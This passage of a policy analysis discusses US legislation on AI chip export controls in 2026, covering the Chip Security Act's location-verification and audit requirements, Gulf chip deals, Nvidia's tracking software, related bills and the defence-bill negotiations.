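The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need only about ten more employees to carry out the March version of the bill, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the rule, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. They could not also inspect data centres around the world, so operators or private auditors would presumably do most of the checking. CBO also expected BIS to deny more licences under the bill.

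### Would it cover the Gulf deals?

The June text would cover chips sold under the Gulf deals because it applies to exports to any foreign country. It would apply whether or not the buyer needs a licence, so it would also cover G42, which has been able to receive chips without one since July 2026. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave a reason for the bill that fits the Gulf well. "If we're going to export advanced AI chips, we need confidence" that the Chinese military won't end up with them, he said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

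Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different buyers. It might require an outside auditor to count the 1,000 H200s at the imaginary Abu Dhabi data centre every quarter, but it could probably rely on Microsoft's own attestations for a Microsoft site nearby.

G42 is a harder case. It could attest to its own chips if Commerce considered it reliable. It might also qualify as an American company if it moved its headquarters to the United States to meet BIS's April 2027 condition. The same managers could then vouch for the same chips on behalf of an American company, although Commerce would still have to accept that they controlled the chips securely.

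The Act would leave several of the gaps in the Gulf deals open:

- The mandatory mechanisms would detect chips that had moved to China, but not Chinese customers renting chips that stayed in Abu Dhabi.
- It sets no limit on how many chips a country can buy and no protection for model weights.
- Chips that arrived before the final rule would probably escape the requirement unless they later changed hands. At the reported rate of 500,000 a year, the UAE could receive a great many by the end of 2027. BIS might still be able to check their location under its new enforcement powers.

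### How a ping locates a chip

In a location check, a server at a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server.

Suppose the server is in Abu Dhabi and a smuggler has taken the chip to Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometres away. A signal would take at least 40 milliseconds to get there and back, so the chip could not pass as one in Abu Dhabi. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. To fake the chip's location, the smuggler would have to extract its secret key and use it on another device near Abu Dhabi.

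The method is less precise in practice, because signals in cables travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and rarely take the shortest route. It could easily distinguish the Gulf from China, but might not reliably distinguish northern Vietnam from southern China.

A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet, and BIS would then know only that the chip had stopped responding. That is still useful, but maintenance, a firewall or a customer that keeps its network isolated for security can have the same effect. Someone would have to investigate each case, and by then a stolen chip might already be in China.

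Chip smuggling is extensive enough that even imperfect location verification is worth having. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), which introduces a CSET study of how far location verification can help BIS, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A list of chips that fail to report their location would at least help BIS decide which sites to visit first.

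Audits work even when chips are offline, but a dishonest operator that knows the date could borrow servers for the day. An auditor who checked serial numbers would have a good chance of noticing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's word "periodic" does not require random or short-notice visits like those used in nuclear inspections. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound. Commerce could solve the problem by requiring unannounced audits in its rule.

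Rehman also complains that the deadlines are much too long and suspects that chip companies lobbied for them. The deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could move faster.

### Kill switches and customer records

Nvidia objected that a built-in control could become a security weakness. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that backdoors and kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. If foreign buyers believed that Washington could switch off their data centres, some might well choose another supplier.

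The June text largely answers this objection. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, hardware changes, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a set area), or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. But it does not prohibit such requirements either, so Commerce could still try to impose them under its other powers. Any software that reports a location could also contain a flaw that hackers might exploit, and Commerce would have to study that risk before strengthening the mechanisms.

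A ping reveals roughly where a machine is but not what work it is doing. The record of each chip's current user would be more sensitive because it could reveal a company's plans to its competitors or show how much computing power the UAE's armed forces had. Some countries also restrict sending data abroad, and Commerce would have to explain how the rule would work there.

The bill would apply ECRA's confidentiality provision to this information. Committees could still request it, but the public would not learn whether G42 had passed its audits.

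### Nvidia's own tracking software

By late 2026 Nvidia had made it much harder to argue that tracking was impractical. According to Faisal, it announced on 30 November that "neocloud" customers outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) would have to use Fleet Intelligence. This software can track processors for US government audits.

This could put tracking in place at some foreign sites well before a rule under the Chip Security Act. But it would not cover large cloud companies such as Microsoft, which are not neoclouds, and it is unclear whether Nvidia counts G42 or Humain as one. The software is also poorly suited to H200s, so it would be of little use at the imaginary data centre in Abu Dhabi.

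A company's own policy has the same weakness as BIS's informal policies, because whoever made it can change it. Nvidia announced the requirement three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, when it needed to show that it took smuggling seriously. It may be less keen to enforce the policy against a large customer once Congress loses interest. Nvidia's policy also does not bind AMD, whereas the Act would cover both companies.

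### American buyers first

In 2025, senators added a safeguard for American buyers to the defence bill. The GAIN AI Act would have required major chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before exporting, and barred them from giving foreign customers better prices, according to *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. Its supporters worried that start-ups and small businesses were waiting behind Chinese technology giants for chips.

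The Senate passed its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 to 20. The vote was on the whole bill, so it is weak evidence of how many senators would have supported the chip provision alone. Nvidia then lobbied to remove the provision, with White House backing, and the final defence bill did not include it.

At the December 2026 hearing, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and that Huang now claimed to support it.

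BIS kept part of the idea in its January 2026 rule on H200s for China, but not in its UAE rule. A statute could have covered both countries, but it would have needed a workable definition of an outstanding order. Otherwise, an American company could hold up exports by ordering chips years before it had anywhere to install them.

### Rented chips and chipmaking equipment

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority under ECRA to control remote access, which BIS for years did not treat as an export. The House passed the bill in January 2026.

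BIS issued a rule in November 2026 without waiting for the Senate, but the rule relies on the agency's existing authority over the chips. A statute would let BIS regulate the rental of chips directly, which would help with data centres that already have all the chips they need. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that negotiators agreed in early December also included remote-access language backed by the Pennsylvania Republican Dave McCormick, so Congress might no longer need a separate bill.

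The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026), would restrict the machines that make chips. According to Faisal, it would limit sales to China of equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement that ASML get American permission. The bill would have little direct effect on Gulf deals, but if China could make more of its own chips, it would have less need to smuggle them and could offer more to buyers in the Gulf.

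### The defence bill in 2026

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes the bill a useful way to pass measures that might never get a vote of their own. According to *Tech* (2026), in mid-July the sponsors planned to add all three export-control bills to the Senate's version through a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the bill's managers assemble. Chow reported that the Chinese embassy objected, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

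The defence bill soon met opposition unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by only 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also planned to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification requirements.

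Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the limits on chip exports to China, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small AI news site.

House and Senate leaders nevertheless agreed to include the three bills. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last holdout, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico.

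Five days later, the U.S. House of Representatives released its text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It has nine divisions, including one on water projects and another on forests, so a dispute unrelated to chips could delay the chip provisions. AIAIAI.FYI reported that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days.

That forecast was soon out of date, because the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a different text on 8 December, within hours of the House's. They did not mention the chip bills in their announcement, and it is unclear whether their text includes them. Politico called the competing releases unprecedented and reported that the compromise appeared to have collapsed, according to Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026).

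As of 9 December, it was unclear what had caused the split or how the chambers would settle it. Neither had passed a final bill, so none of the export-control measures was law. Congress also had to agree on government funding by 11 December. If it doesn't pass the defence bill before the new Congress meets in early January, members will have to reintroduce the three bills.

### Would Trump sign it?

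The White House's record is mixed. It helped remove the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and David Sacks, then its AI adviser, opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026. But its AI Action Plan told Commerce to explore location verification, and Huizenga presents the Chip Security Act as a way to carry that out.

Trump may also want tighter controls than his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, does. Sources told Caputo and Curi (*Scoop*, 2026) that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's chip sales to China three times while Lutnick stalled. If they are right, a statutory deadline might help Trump as much as it constrained him. But the sources were unnamed, and Trump himself had approved the H200 sales.

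It is unclear whether the president would sign a defence bill that contained all three measures. In July he said he would sign no other legislation until the SAVE America Act reached him, according to Lee, so he could also reject the bill for reasons unrelated to chips. Vetoing the whole defence bill would be much more awkward for him than vetoing a separate chip bill, which is one reason the sponsors chose this route.

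### Statute against discretion

The best argument for a statute is that it would be harder to abandon than the AI Diffusion Rule was. Repealing the Chip Security Act would require a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature. BIS could still neglect to enforce the Act, but that would mean ignoring an instruction from Congress, and a later administration could start enforcing it immediately.

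Commerce could also waive the requirements, but the June text makes this difficult. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to show that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips available in sufficient volume, and give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. As long as China lacks enough good chips for itself, Commerce would struggle to make an honest case for a waiver.

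A statute would also treat buyers more equally than private deals do, because every foreign buyer would need some form of verification. But Commerce could vary the mechanism by region and company, and could consider "foreign policy objectives." It might demand location checks from a Malaysian company but accept attestations from G42 because the UAE had promised to invest in the United States. Competitors and members of Congress could object to those differences if they appeared in the published rule, but they would find them much harder to spot if Commerce set them company by company.

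Critics of legislation worry that technical limits will become outdated. This is a serious problem for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which uses fixed performance numbers. The Chip Security Act avoids most of this problem by referring to BIS's control list and requiring Commerce to keep the definition up to date. The drawback is that BIS could remove a chip from the Act's coverage by changing the list, though ECRA would require it to notify Congress first.

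Allies may also need exceptions that Congress did not foresee. A government might refuse American auditors at a military site, or its privacy law might forbid sharing customer records. The June text handles this fairly well by letting Commerce choose another mechanism. Commerce would also have to tell Congress if it recommended easier exports to countries whose chips had the mechanisms. A partner such as Saudi Arabia could then accept tracking in return for faster access, on terms that other countries could see and request.

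The bill gives Commerce more discretion over reporting than it needs. There is a case for flexibility in how operators check their chips, since a method that suits Microsoft may not suit a new company in Abu Dhabi. There is much less reason for flexibility in reporting failed checks. Congress could require every operator to report a failed check to BIS within a few days, which would add little burden because the operator would already know about it.
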